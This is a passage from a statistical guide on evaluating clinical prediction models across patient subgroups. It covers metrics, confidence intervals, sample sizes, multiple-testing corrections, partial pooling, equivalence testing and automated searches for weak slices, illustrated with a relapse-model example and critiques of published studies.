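Their advice mostly concerns judging or comparing whole models. A slice analysis has to depart from it by including sensitivity and specificity at the clinic's threshold in every slice table, because they determine how many patients the clinic misses and how many it follows up unnecessarily. The two-slice example shows that they are easy to misread on their own, so the O/E ratio or calibration plot must appear beside them. The plot of predicted risks is also useful because it shows whether a slice's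 AUROC is low because its patients all have similar risks.

#### The case for a single number

There are reasonable arguments for giving each slice one summary figure instead of a table of nine or more entries. The table is a lot to read, and someone comparing hundreds of slices needs a score to sort them by. A committee choosing between two versions of a model may also find that a mixed set of measures doesn't settle which is better.

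When two models make predictions for the same slice, the event rate and case mix are the same for both, so the model with the lower Brier score has the more accurate predictions overall. Van Calster and colleagues agree that the Brier score and similar measures are useful for comparing models on the same dataset. These measures are strictly proper, meaning that only the correct probabilities give the best expected score.

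The argument fails when someone uses the number to compare slices. In the relapse example, the answer depends on the choice of summary.

| Summary | Treated before | Never treated before | Slice that looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.5% | 80.0% | Almost no difference |
| F1 score | 0.62 | 0.58 | Never treated before |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.49 | 0.50 | Almost no difference |
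| Average of sensitivity and specificity | 72.5% | 80.0% | Treated before |
| Weighted errors per patient | 0.61 | 0.31 | Treated before |

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between the model's flags and the outcomes. Some researchers consider it the most comprehensive summary of classification, yet it barely reflects a 25-point gap in sensitivity. Weighted errors, the idea behind a measure called expected cost, count each missed relapse as four times as bad as a false alarm, in line with the clinic's 20% threshold. They give the most sensible answer here, but they still don't allow a fair comparison between slices. The perfect model described earlier would have 0.46 weighted errors per patient in the mostly low-risk slice and 0.64 in the mostly high-risk slice, although its predictions are equally correct in both.

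The table below lists the measures with their uses and their main pitfalls.

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead between slices |
|---|---|---|
| Event rate | How common the outcome is in the slice | Differences in treatment or in checking for the outcome can change it |
| Sensitivity | The share of outcomes the model catches at the clinic's threshold | Falls in low-risk slices even when every prediction is right |
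| Specificity | The share of patients without the outcome who avoid a false alarm | Falls in high-risk slices even when every prediction is right |
| Positive predictive value | How often a flag is correct | Rises with the event rate, so a slice with many missed cases can look better |
| Accuracy | The share of patients on the correct side of the threshold | Can be equal in two slices when the model misses far more cases in one |
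| F1 score | A combination of sensitivity and positive predictive value | Rises with the event rate and ignores true negatives |
| AUROC within the slice | How well the model ranks patients in the slice | Falls when patients have similar risks; does not change if all risks are too low |
| Group-level AUROC | Ranking in all pairs that involve the slice | Opposite errors can cancel out |
| AUPRC | Positive predictive value across levels of sensitivity | Rises with the event rate |
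| O/E ratio | Whether risks are too low or too high on average | Errors in opposite directions cancel out; small absolute gaps look large when events are rare |
| Calibration slope | Whether predictions are too extreme or too close together | Can be near 1 when all risks are too low; imprecise when predicted risks vary little |
| Calibration curve | Where in the range of risk the predictions are wrong | Unreliable in slices with few outcomes |
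| Brier score | Overall error, for comparing models on the same patients | Falls when the outcome is rare |
| Scaled Brier score | Improvement over predicting the slice's event rate for everyone | Falls when patients have similar risks |
| Net benefit | Whether using the model leads to better decisions | Its maximum is the event rate, so slices with more outcomes tend to score higher |

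## Telling a real gap from chance

The patients in a held-out set are a sample. If different people had come to the hospital in the test period, every figure in the slice tables would have been slightly different, and those for small slices could have been very different. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the analyst drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

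### Intervals for a slice and for its gap

For sensitivity, the calculation needs only the observed sensitivity p and the number of patients with the outcome, n:

standard error = √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

The 95% interval is roughly p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 240), or 3.2 points, for previously treated patients and 1.7 points for never-treated patients. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, 3.6 points. The 25-point gap therefore has a 95% interval of about 18 to 32 points, far from zero.

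| Measure | Treated before | Never treated before | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 55% (49 to 61) | 80% (76 to 83) | 25 points (18 to 32) |
| Specificity | 90% (87 to 92) | 80% (78 to 81) | 10 points (7 to 13) |
| O/E ratio | 1.50 (1.35 to 1.67) | 1.00 (0.93 to 1.08) | 1.50 times (1.32 to 1.71) |
| AUROC | 0.84 (0.81 to 0.87) | 0.88 (0.86 to 0.90) | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.07) |

The gap needs its own interval because the intervals for the two groups can overlap slightly even when the interval for the gap excludes zero, as in the AUROC row. The slice should be compared with its complement, not the whole held-out set, because the formula assumes that the two groups share no patients.

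The interval for the O/E ratio uses a formula that *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley, 2026) lists as standard. The variance of the ratio's logarithm is (1 − event rate) ÷ number of outcomes, which is 0.70 ÷ 240 for previously treated patients.

The simple formula for sensitivity breaks down in small slices. If a model catches 10 relapses out of 10, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which the table uses for sensitivity and specificity, avoids this:

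[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 10 out of 10, the 95% Wilson interval is 72% to 100%. Small subgroups can also make intervals for other measures unreliable. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compared how well two clinical models ranked patients within subgroups. In its simulations, simple confidence intervals were too narrow until a subgroup had about 100 patients.

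When a measure has no convenient formula for a confidence interval, analysts use the bootstrap. They draw patients at random from the held-out set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, and then recalculate the gap. After 1,000 or more repeats, the middle 95% of the results forms the 95% confidence interval. *One Size Fits None* (2025) used a bootstrap test to compare subgroups in a mortality model and found wide intervals in many of the smaller ones. If a model makes many predictions per patient, as sepsis models do, the analyst should resample patients rather than individual predictions, because predictions for one person tend to be right or wrong together.

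All these intervals apply only to patients like those in the held-out set. Van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, analysed 1,603 external validations of 469 cardiovascular models. They estimated that a model's true AUROC typically varies between settings with a standard deviation of about 0.055. The 0.04 gap in the relapse example is smaller than that, so the analyst cannot assume it would be the same size at another hospital.

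### How many outcomes a slice needs

Suppose that 100 of the 800 previously treated patients are 75 or over (not 400, as in the earlier illustration of overlap). Thirty of them relapse and the model catches 14, a sensitivity of 47% with an interval of 30% to 64%, which includes the 55% for previously treated patients of all ages. Among those under 75, the model catches 118 of 210 relapses, or 56%. The gap between the two age groups is about 10 points, with an interval from 29 points worse for the older patients to 10 points better. These data cannot show whether older age makes the model's problem with previously treated patients worse.

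A slice of 2,000 patients with 30 relapses would have the same interval, because only the relapses count towards sensitivity. Rearranging the formula for the standard error gives the number of outcomes needed for a chosen margin of error:

outcomes needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

| Target for a sensitivity of 55% | Outcomes needed | Patients at a 30% event rate | Patients at a 5% event rate |
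|---|---|---|---|
| Within 15 points | 43 | 144 | 860 |
| Within 10 points | 96 | 320 | 1,920 |
| Within 5 points | 381 | 1,270 | 7,620 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many outcomes. For specificity, the same formula gives the number of patients without the outcome.

AUROC depends on both groups, but the rarer one limits its precision. Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen (2025), in *powerROC*, describe a free web tool that calculates the sample size for an AUROC. The user enters the expected AUROC (θ), the event rate (φ) and a target width for the 95% interval. The tool raises the number of patients (N) one at a time until this variance is small enough:

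variance = θ(1 − θ) × [1 + (N/2 − 1) × (1 − θ)/(2 − θ) + (N/2 − 1) × θ/(1 + θ)] ÷ [φ(1 − φ)N²]

One recommendation is a confidence interval no wider than 0.1, which gives the AUROC to within about 0.05 either way. For example, suppose a model predicts hospital deaths among intensive care patients, with an expected AUROC of 0.81 and an event rate of 20%. Evaluating it with that precision takes at least 450 patients, of whom 90 die.

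For previously treated patients in the relapse example, the same formula gives a required sample of 294 patients, including 88 who relapse. If only 5% relapsed, the slice would need about 1,290 patients but only 65 relapses. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, but Grolleau and colleagues warn that such rules can give samples that are too small or needlessly large. Their tool covers only the AUROC, and with 88 relapses, sensitivity would still be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

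Slices defined by several characteristics often contain far fewer patients than this. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, describe a test set of 5,000 patients with diabetes that included 2,689 women. Of these women, 620 were over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 groups defined by sex, age and ethnicity had fewer than 25 patients.

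If a slice is too small to tell a real gap from chance, the best remedy is more data, from a longer test period or from other hospitals using the same model. Merging small slices into an "other" category increases the sample size but can hide a serious error in one of them. It is safer to merge only groups that clinicians consider alike, and to do so before seeing results.

Some measures need fewer outcomes than others. If the model expected 20 relapses among the 100 older patients, the O/E ratio would be 1.50 with an interval of 1.11 to 2.02. This would show that the model underestimates their risk, even though its sensitivity in this group is very uncertain. If nothing else works, the analyst lists the slice as untested, as the slice plan requires, and reports its counts and interval. Clinicians can still review the missed cases one by one.

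### A model tested on six failures

*Preoperative MRI features for predicting microvascular decompression outcomes in trigeminal neuralgia* (Chen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a slice can look better tested than it is. Trigeminal neuralgia is a severe facial pain that surgeons can often relieve by moving a blood vessel away from the nerve. The researchers built models to predict whether the operation would succeed, using 100 patients at one hospital in Jining, China. The operation succeeded in 93 patients and failed in six, and one was lost to follow-up. The researchers then compared their best model's performance in two age groups.

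| | Under 65 | 65 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 46 | 54 |
| Patients without a success | 4 | 3 |
| AUROC | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Reported 95% interval | 0.714 to 0.942 | 0.728 to 0.953 |
| 95% interval from the formula above | 0.63 to 1 | 0.63 to 1 |

(The counts of patients without a success come from the reported success rates. They add up to seven, probably because they include the patient lost to follow-up.)

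The paper reports that the model performed robustly across age groups, with a p-value of 0.74 for the difference. But the AUROC in the older group depends on how the model ranked only three failures against 51 successes. Moving one of those failures from the best possible rank to the worst would lower the AUROC by 0.33. By the formula, the gap between the age groups could be about 0.3 in either direction, and even this estimate is rough with so few failures. Among patients with symptoms for less than two years, the AUROC of 0.892 depends on how the model ranked a single failure.

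Chen and colleagues called the subgroup analyses exploratory and advised caution because there were so few failures. Other reasons for doubt are that their table of correct and incorrect predictions implies 16 failures, although only six patients had one, and that the model used 12 predictors, two for each of the six failures.

In *Development and validation of a risk prediction model for postpartum metabolic syndrome*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) described their model's performance across subgroups as stable. Their validation set had 118 women, 16 of whom had the outcome. For a slice of nine women, they reported an AUROC of 0.767 without a confidence interval. AUROC is calculated from pairs of one woman with the outcome and one without, and nine women give at most 20 such pairs, too few to show that performance is stable.

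### Testing many slices

When there is no real gap, a test at the 5% significance level gives a false alarm one time in 20. An analyst who checks ten slices on four metrics runs 40 tests. If the tests are independent and the model performs equally well everywhere, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Overlapping slices and related metrics make the tests less independent, which usually lowers that chance, but a false alarm remains likely.

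Chance also exaggerates how bad the worst slice is. Suppose the model has a true sensitivity of 72.5% in each of 40 slices, and each slice has 30 relapses. The standard error is 8.2 points, and the lowest of the 40 results will on average be about 2.2 standard errors below the truth. The worst slice will therefore show a sensitivity of around 55%, the same as for previously treated patients, even though the model is no weaker there. Its sensitivity in new patients would probably be near 72.5%, so a slice found by searching needs a confirmation set. With 240 relapses per slice, the worst of the 40 would be at about 66%, so chance cannot plausibly explain the 55% among previously treated patients.

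The two common ways to correct for the number of tests both use the p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real gap.

- Bonferroni: divide 5% by the number of tests and flag only the slices with p-values below the result. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less, whether or not the tests are independent.
- Benjamini-Hochberg: rank the p-values from smallest to largest and compare each with 5% × rank ÷ number of tests. Find the last p-value that is within its limit, and flag that slice and all those ranked above it. This controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged slices that are false alarms.

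The table below applies both to ten made-up slices.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | Both |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 | Both |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.015 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.020 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.025 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 6 | 0.035 | 0.005 | 0.030 | Neither |
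| 7 to 10 | 0.09 or more | 0.005 | 0.035 to 0.050 | Neither |

Without a correction, the analyst would flag six slices.

Bonferroni suits a short list of slices and conclusions where a mistake would be serious, such as a decision to stop using the model for a group. False discovery control suits a longer list where a flag only leads to a closer look. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) similarly use a stricter standard for certifying a group as well served than for flagging it, because they consider a wrong certification worse than a wrong flag. Their example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They checked 58 groups defined by race, sex and age for false positive rates more than five points above average, and allowed an expected 10% of the flags to be wrong.

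For certification, they use the bootstrap to calculate bounds that hold for all groups at once. In each resample, they record the largest error across the groups, adjusted for group size, and the 95th percentile of these errors sets the width of the bounds. Because each resample includes every group, the method still works when groups overlap. Benjamini-Hochberg is less general because its guarantee covers only independent tests and some kinds of dependence. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) combine it with their own test and prove that the combination works in large samples when the groups do not overlap.

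Any correction for multiple testing makes real gaps harder to detect. With 40 tests, Bonferroni raises the smallest gap an analyst can reliably detect in a slice by about 45%. The 25-point gap in sensitivity remains clearly significant, with a corrected interval of 13 to 37 points, but the gap in AUROC, with an uncorrected p-value of about 0.02, does not. Because missing a slice where the model performs poorly can harm patients, the analyst should also report the uncorrected intervals and the number of tests run.

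### Borrowing information from other slices

Small slices give noisy results, but patients outside a slice can still provide some information about it. Partial pooling uses this by moving each slice's result towards a central value, and it moves the noisiest results furthest. In its simplest form:

pooled estimate = w × slice's own result + (1 − w) × central value

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + v)

A slice's observed sensitivity can be adjusted for chance by averaging it with a central value, giving the slice's own result a weight of w = τ²/(τ² + v). Here v is the squared standard error of the slice's result, and τ is the standard deviation of the true sensitivities across slices. For the 30 relapses among older, previously treated patients, the standard error is 9.1 points. If τ is about 5 points, w is 0.23. With a central value of 55%, the estimate moves from 47% to 53%.

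Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, apply the idea to a set of performance measures. They build a second model, the evaluation model, which describes the scores the clinical model gives to different kinds of patients.

1. Choose a form for the evaluation model. For example, scores might follow a normal distribution whose average depends on age, sex, ethnicity, body mass index and whether the patient had the outcome.
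2. Fit it to all the patients at once, so that older men, for instance, provide information about older women.
3. Check how well it predicts scores that it was not fitted to. If it does worse in a slice than a simple smoothed curve of that slice's own scores, revise it or go back to the ordinary estimate.
4. Simulate a large number of scores for each slice from the fitted model, and calculate the AUROC, false positive rate and positive predictive value from them.
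5. Use the bootstrap to put an interval on each result.

The researchers tested this on 96,229 hospital admissions of people with diabetes. They treated the results from the full set as the truth and compared them with both kinds of estimate from samples of 5,000 patients. The pooled estimates were closer on average, with the largest gains in the smallest groups. Simulated data on heart disease risk gave similar results.

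Pooling can also hide a slice that really is unusual. If the analyst had pooled the older, previously treated patients towards the overall sensitivity of 72.5%, the slice's estimated sensitivity would have been 67% instead of 53%, and it would have looked only slightly weak. In the extreme case, the central value replaces the slice's own result entirely. According to *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026), this reduces the expected squared error only if the slice's true value is within one standard error (about 9 points here) of the central value.

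Miller and colleagues had this problem too. When the clinical model's scores depended on combinations of characteristics, an evaluation model that only added up separate effects estimated AUROC much less accurately than the ordinary method. The check in step 3 detected this. The evaluation models' intervals were also too narrow. In the hardest simulation, their 95% intervals contained the true AUROC 72% of the time when the model allowed for pairs of characteristics and 54% when it did not, compared with 92% for the ordinary method. Miller and colleagues call this slight overconfidence, which seems to understate the problem.

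The same trade-off appears when statisticians pool treatment effects across subgroups in clinical trials. In simulations, *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024) found that pooling lowered the average error. But for some subgroups that truly differed, one method's 95% intervals contained the true effect as little as 78% of the time.

Herlihy and colleagues later designed a method that reduces the problem by modeling each performance measure directly. The model includes a term for every combination of characteristics and a penalty that shrinks the terms the data do not support, so a slice with enough data can keep its own result. In their experiments, this method was more accurate than model-based metrics. Whichever method analysts use, they should report the pooled and unpooled results side by side. A large difference between the two is a reason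 to collect more data on that slice.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

A test can fail to find a gap because there is none or because the slice is too small. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, demonstrated this with synthetic patients and 16 simulated diseases. They measured the largest gap in true or false positive rates between groups, and calculated the smallest gap that each comparison could reliably detect:

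smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √[2p(1 − p) ÷ n]

The smallest gap a comparison can reliably detect depends on n, the number of patients with the disease in the smallest group, and p, a reference rate set at 0.30. The gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. But the smallest age group had only about 30 patients with the disease, so the comparison could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more. The gap between racial groups was 27 points and was significant for 11 diseases. The gap by food security was smaller, at 19 points, but was significant for all 16 because its groups had more patients with the disease.

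If a model passes whenever a test finds no significant gap, testing fewer patients makes it easier to pass. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) points out that in large datasets, by contrast, even trivial gaps become significant. Its solution is equivalence testing, in which the analyst chooses a tolerable margin in advance and the model passes only if there is enough evidence that the gap is smaller. This requires the whole 90% interval for the gap to lie within the margin. The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each end of the margin.

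The table below uses a 10-point margin for sensitivity. The figures in the last two rows are new. A positive gap means the model does worse in the group named first.

| Comparison | Gap | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated before and never treated before | 25 points | 19 to 31 | Gap exceeds the margin |
| Treated before, 75 or over and under 75 | 10 points | −6 to 26 | Undecided |
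| Men and women, 400 relapses each | 1 point | −4 to 6 | Gap is within the margin |
| Two groups with 20,000 relapses each | 2 points | 1 to 3 | Gap is within the margin, though statistically significant |

An ordinary significance test would have labelled both the second and third rows "no significant difference". Choosing the margin is a clinical judgement about how much extra risk patients can reasonably bear. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) recommends publishing the margin with the interval so that readers can see how much the result depends on it. For the trigeminal neuralgia model, the AUROCs of the age groups would count as equivalent only with a margin of about 0.27, which is more than half the distance between chance (0.5) and perfect discrimination (1.0).

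*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes how a company evaluated its own software for deciding whether planned care meets approval guidelines. The company checked whether the intervals for differences in error rates fell within a preset tolerance and were narrow enough to support a conclusion.

Tang and colleagues distinguish two purposes for testing against a margin. They certify a gap as too large only if the lower end of its interval is above the margin, which limits false alarms. To screen for early signs of trouble, they use a more sensitive test that allows more false alarms when the gap is close to the margin. A slice whose gap is not certified as too large may still be unsafe.

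Showing that a slice is good enough takes many outcomes. If the model's true sensitivity is 72.5% everywhere and the held-out set has 800 relapses, a slice needs about 150 of them for an 80% chance of showing that its sensitivity is no more than 10 points worse than in the rest of the patients. With only 30 relapses, a slice would fail this test even with no observed gap, because the confidence interval would extend about 14 points either way. Most small slices will therefore remain undecided, so the slice plan should state in advance whether the clinic will use the model for those patients in the meantime.

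## Searching for weak slices nobody listed

A slice plan covers only the groups someone thought of. The plan for the relapse model has ten rows, while a hospital record holds hundreds of facts about each patient. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, took 91 patient features, mostly other illnesses, and counted 34,716 slices that combine at most two of them. Nobody can review that many by hand. Even if a model worked equally well in all of them, testing each slice at the 5% level would still flag about 1,700.

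Several programs can search for weak slices, and they differ in how they score a slice, how many they try and how they guard against chance findings. Every slice they return is exploratory, so the analyst has to measure the model's performance on it again in patients who were not included in the search.

### Exhaustive search

The simplest approach is to test every possible slice. Slice Finder, a program built by Chung and colleagues, does this in order, from simple slices to complicated ones. This analysis follows their definition of a slice.

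1. Turn every feature into categories. Numbers become ranges, and rare categories go into an "other" group.
2. Give each patient a loss, usually log loss, for the error in that patient's prediction.
3. Calculate an effect size for every slice with one condition.
4. Take the slices whose effect size passes a minimum, and test them for statistical significance, largest slice first.
5. Report the slices that pass. Add another condition to the rest and repeat, until the program has found as many slices as the analyst asked for.

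The effect size compares the gap in loss with how much the loss varies between patients:

effect size = √2 × (mean loss in slice − mean loss in complement) ÷ √(variance in slice + variance in complement)

By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The significance test is Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to differ in size and variance:

t = (mean loss in slice − mean loss in complement) ÷ √(variance in slice ÷ patients in slice + variance in complement ÷ patients in complement)

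Slice Finder sets a minimum effect size because even a trivial gap can be statistically significant in a large dataset, and it tests for significance because a large gap in a small dataset could be due to chance.

The choice of loss determines what the search can find. The table below shows three ways of scoring the slice of previously treated patients from the relapse example.

| Loss | Treated before | Never treated before | Effect size | t |
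|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for any error | 0.205 | 0.200 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| 4 for a missed relapse, 1 for a false alarm | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 6.1 |
| 1 for a missed relapse, relapsed patients only | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 6.9 |

If every error counts the same, the search misses the slice. With the clinic's weights the gap is clearly significant, but the effect size is still small because most patients in the slice do not relapse. Chung and colleagues and Subbaswamy and colleagues both used a minimum effect size of 0.4 in their experiments, which would have removed this slice despite its 25-point gap in sensitivity. An analyst who cares about missed outcomes should run a separate search among the patients who had the outcome.

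Log loss is higher for patients whose risk is closer to 50%, even when the predicted risk is exactly right. In the earlier example of a perfect model, the mean log loss is 0.38 in the mostly low-risk slice and 0.55 in the mostly high-risk one, an effect size of 0.31. A search on log loss will therefore tend to list slices of the sickest patients first, whether or not the model is wrong about them. The O/E ratio of each slice it returns shows which have a calibration problem.

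#### Controlling false alarms during a search

The Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections require the number of tests in advance, but the number of slices Slice Finder will test isn't known until it stops. It therefore uses alpha-investing, which works like a budget that starts at 5%. Each test uses some of the budget, and each discovery adds to it. This keeps the expected number of false discoveries to at most 5% of the expected number of all discoveries.

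Slice Finder risks its whole budget on every test. Chung and colleagues chose this policy because the method tests the largest and simplest slices first, and these are the most likely to be real findings. However, an early failed test can leave little or no budget for later slices.

#### How the search grows

The number of slices rises steeply with the number of conditions. For 91 yes-or-no features, the counts are:

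| Conditions per slice | Possible slices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 182 |
| 2 | 16,380 |
| 3 | 971,880 |
| 4 | 42.8 million |

(The count of 34,716 is higher than the first two rows together, presumably because features such as the season of admission have more than two values.)

Slice Finder saves time by never adding conditions to a slice it has already reported. After reporting "treated before", for example, it would not check whether the misses were concentrated in previously treated patients without a marker result. It can also save time by splitting the work between processors or running on a sample of the patients, though a sample may lose small slices.

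To test the program, Chung and colleagues planted weak slices in made-up data and in census data by flipping half the labels in randomly chosen groups. The exhaustive search recovered these slices more accurately than a decision tree, mainly because the planted slices could overlap and a tree can only divide the data into separate groups.

Searching every slice takes little computation for a dataset like the one in the relapse example, where twenty yes-or-no features make only 800 slices of one or two conditions. The search becomes difficult with hundreds of features or with slices of three or more conditions.

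### Working back from the worst-predicted patients

Subbaswamy and colleagues designed a method called AFISP to avoid testing every combination of patient characteristics. It first finds the patients for whom the prediction model does worst, then looks for rules that describe them.

1. The analyst chooses the features that may define a slice. The model need not use them as inputs.
2. AFISP estimates each patient's expected loss from those features alone, so two patients with the same features get the same figure.
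3. It ranks patients by expected loss and takes the worst 5%, 10%, 20% and so on, measuring the model's AUROC in each of these subsets.
4. The analyst sets a minimum acceptable AUROC and keeps the largest subset that falls below it.
5. A rule-learning program, SIRUS, looks for short descriptions that separate this subset from everyone else, such as "anaemia and lung disease". It builds many decision trees and keeps the rules that recur in them, which makes the rules less dependent on a few patients.
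6. AFISP drops every rule whose slice does not have an AUROC significantly below the minimum, after a correction for multiple tests, or whose effect size is below 0.4.

Without the second step, AFISP would rank patients by their actual loss, and the worst 10% would be the patients whom the model got wrong, including those it got wrong by chance. Averaging the loss over patients with the same features leaves only the errors that the features can explain.

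If the AUROC curve from the third step barely changes as the subset shrinks, no group that these features can describe is much worse than the rest. If the AUROC falls but SIRUS finds no rule, there may be a weak group that short rules cannot capture.

#### The test on 60,998 admissions

The researchers built a model to predict deterioration, meaning death in hospital, an unexpected transfer to intensive care or a long stay there, using data from the start of a hospital stay. The model is based on an alert system that 19 hospitals had used, but is not identical to it. They trained it on patients from one Johns Hopkins hospital and tested it on 60,998 admissions to five hospitals in the same network.

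The AUROC was 0.986 overall and 0.919 in the worst 5% of admissions. As the minimum, the researchers used 0.944, the AUROC of a simpler model on the same admissions. Subsets of about 10% or less fell below it. From the worst 10%, AFISP extracted 13 slices, including these:

| Slice | Patients | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia and nonspecific lung disease | 562 | 0.81 (0.78–0.84) |
| Sepsis and acute respiratory failure | 306 | 0.83 (0.79–0.87) |
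| Sepsis and anaemia | 606 | 0.85 (0.82–0.88) |
| Acute respiratory failure, no bronchitis | 1,095 | 0.89 (0.88–0.91) |
| Acute respiratory failure | 1,137 | 0.89 (0.88–0.91) |
| Sepsis | 1,361 | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) |
| Transferred from a nursing facility | 3,035 | 0.93 (0.92–0.94) |

Nine of the 13 slices combine two conditions, so an analyst who checked one feature at a time would not have listed them.

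Slice Finder searched all 34,716 slices and returned 748. Subbaswamy and colleagues report that these included all 13 slices from AFISP, and that most of the 748 resembled at least one of the 13. It is hard to see how all 13 could have been included, because they set Slice Finder to ignore slices with fewer than 400 patients, and two of AFISP's slices have 310 and 306. Even if all 13 were included, a clinical team would need weeks to review 748 slices, compared with an afternoon for AFISP's 13.

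AFISP's short list leaves out some weak slices. The researchers ran 50 simulations, each with 10,000 patients, ten features and one planted weak slice. They report that AFISP found the slice 83.4% of the time and Slice Finder 94.6%. (These percentages match the midpoints of Wilson intervals for 43 and 49 successes out of 50, so the raw rates were probably 86% and 98%.) The planted slice contained a quarter of all patients, and each outcome in it had a 50% chance of being flipped, so it was much easier to find than most real ones. AFISP's advantage is speed, which the researchers measured with up to 5,000 features.

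#### Doubts about the 13 slices

Sepsis, acute respiratory failure and low blood oxygen are common reasons for intensive care, so slices defined by them are very close to the outcome. If staff coded these diagnoses after discharge, the slices also have the late-recording problem described earlier. Transfer from a nursing facility is a more useful slice because the hospital knows it at admission.

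A narrow case mix could also explain part of the low AUROC of 0.81 in patients with anaemia and lung disease. The slice's expected AUROC and O/E ratio would help show how much. Adding training data from this slice raised its AUROC, which suggests the model was at least part of the problem.

The list also contains fewer than 13 distinct subgroups. Eight of the slices involve nonspecific lung disease or acute respiratory failure, and the two respiratory failure slices in the table differ by only 42 patients. Two other slices are both described as lung disease with low blood oxygen but contain 310 and 1,468 patients, so one of the labels is probably wrong.

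Finally, the researchers used the same admissions to find the weak slices and to measure the model's performance on them. This probably matters little for a fall from 0.986 to 0.81, which is too large to be luck, but it matters more for the slices at 0.92 and 0.93, which are just below the minimum of 0.944.

### Trees that split on model performance

A decision tree divides patients into two groups by whichever condition separates them best, then divides each group in the same way. The trees in this section separate patients for whom the model works well from those for whom it works badly, whereas ordinary trees separate patients by outcome.

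The group at the end of each branch is a slice, and each patient belongs to exactly one. This makes the result easy to read, but it can hide weak slices that overlap. If the tree splits first on age, for example, a problem that affects all dialysis patients is divided among separate branches.

#### PASD

Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining*, describe a method called Prediction Accuracy Subgroup Discovery, or PASD. At each step it tries every feature and cut point and picks the split with the highest score:

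split score = (performance in one group − performance in the other)² ÷ variance of that difference

This formula lets PASD handle AUROC. A standard regression tree needs a loss for each patient, but a single patient has no AUROC because AUROC compares pairs of patients. PASD needs only an AUROC for each group and an estimate of its variance.

In the relapse example, a split on treatment history scores about 48 for sensitivity (a gap of 25 points with a standard error of 3.6) and about 5 for AUROC. A score above 3.84 would be significant at the 5% level for one split chosen in advance, but the tree tries many splits and keeps the best, so a score of 5 is weak evidence of a real difference. A tree grown on AUROC could easily miss the slice that a tree grown on sensitivity would find immediately.

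PASD grows a large tree and then prunes it. It keeps a split only if the split adds more than a fixed penalty (4 by default) to the total score, measured on patients not used to grow the tree.

The penalty makes PASD less likely to split patients into groups. In simulations with 1,000 patients and no real differences in performance, it made no split 97.8% of the time. When there were four true groups, it found exactly the right ones only 3.2% of the time, mostly because it made too few splits. With a lower penalty, it found them more often but also made more false splits.

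Zhang and colleagues applied PASD to 48,909 people from a lung cancer screening trial, using a model that predicts the six-year risk of lung cancer. They repeated the pruning with 1,000 random seeds. In 70% of the runs, the tree made no split, and the AUROC on separate test patients was 0.68. They concluded that the AUROC does not differ substantially between subgroups. This is only moderate evidence, because PASD often missed real groups in the simulations. An analyst who ran the program once would also have had a 30% chance of reporting a split.

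#### The unfairness tree

Neher and Wolfson published a tree method in August 2026 that looks for miscalibration. Its name, the unfairness tree, promises more than it measures, and they point out that a difference in performance is not necessarily unfair. For each feature, the method compares two running totals:

T = largest gap, over all cut points z, between the share of outcomes and the share of predicted risk found in patients whose feature value is z or less

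If the predictions are right at every value of the feature, the two shares rise together and T is close to zero. In the relapse example, previously treated patients account for 240 of the 800 relapses (30.0%) but 160 of the 720 expected relapses (22.2%), so T is 0.078.

To test whether T is larger than expected by chance, the program shuffles the patients' outcomes and predicted risks as pairs, leaving their features in place. This breaks any link between the features and the errors. It recalculates T after each of 500 shuffles, and the p-value is the share of shuffles with a T at least as large as the real one. The program splits on the feature with the smallest p-value if that p-value passes a Bonferroni correction, and only then looks for the best cut point. If no feature passes, it stops.

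Because T compares shares, it cannot detect an error that scales every patient's predicted risk by the same factor. If a model predicted two thirds of the true risk for every patient, T would be zero for every feature, so the analyst still needs the overall O/E ratio. The same approach works for sensitivity, with the share of caught outcomes in place of the share of predicted risk. The method can also use the estimated outcome without treatment instead of the recorded outcome.

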